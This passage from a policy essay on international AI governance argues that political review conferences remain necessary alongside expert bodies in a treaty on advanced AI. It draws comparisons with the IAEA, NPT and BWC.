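Finally, governments may not let experts decide a question of national security. Finke expects states to disagree with an expert council about which risks matter most, and to see its power as a limit on their sovereignty. The IAEA's experience supports this, since its Board could write stronger inspection rules but each state had to accept them. The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold is a weak counterexample, because the EU has a common parliament and court, and the Act does not cover military uses.

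This objection applies only to giving a body of scientists the final decision. Such a body could still propose changes, publish its evidence and act for a few weeks in an emergency. Governments have accepted more than that in the ozone treaty.

### Why political conferences are still needed

Review conferences would still be useful even if technical decisions were made faster. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk is worth accepting for faster medical research. They also can't settle how to share the benefits of AI, or whether a country that stays behind the leaders deserves something in return. Similar questions about fairness have divided the NPT's parties for decades. A technical body that tried to answer these questions for AI would soon lose the trust it needed for its other work.

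Governments also need a place to deal with problems the treaty does not mention. The superintelligence draft assumes that dangerous models will need large numbers of specialised chips. Its drafters acknowledge that a new method that needed fewer chips would probably force the parties to update the agreement and would make enforcement much harder. Adjusting a compute limit could not solve that problem. The parties would have to agree on what else to control, and those new duties should go back to national legislatures.

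Review by all the parties also gives weaker states their main chance to question stronger ones. Under the superintelligence draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty without any other party's consent. A conference every three years would at least make them explain their decisions in public. It would be more useful if the two governments had to answer written questions before it opened. The NPT's parties came close to accepting such a plan in 2026.

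A review conference could work by consensus, since agreement among all the parties carries more weight when courts or governments later interpret the treaty. But the treaty's limits, inspections and staff should continue even if the conference fails, unlike the BWC's support unit, which needs the conference's agreement to continue. The parties should be able to call an extra meeting when something important happens, as a majority of the BWC's parties once did. For an AI treaty, a third of the parties might be a better threshold than a majority, because a year's delay could matter much more.
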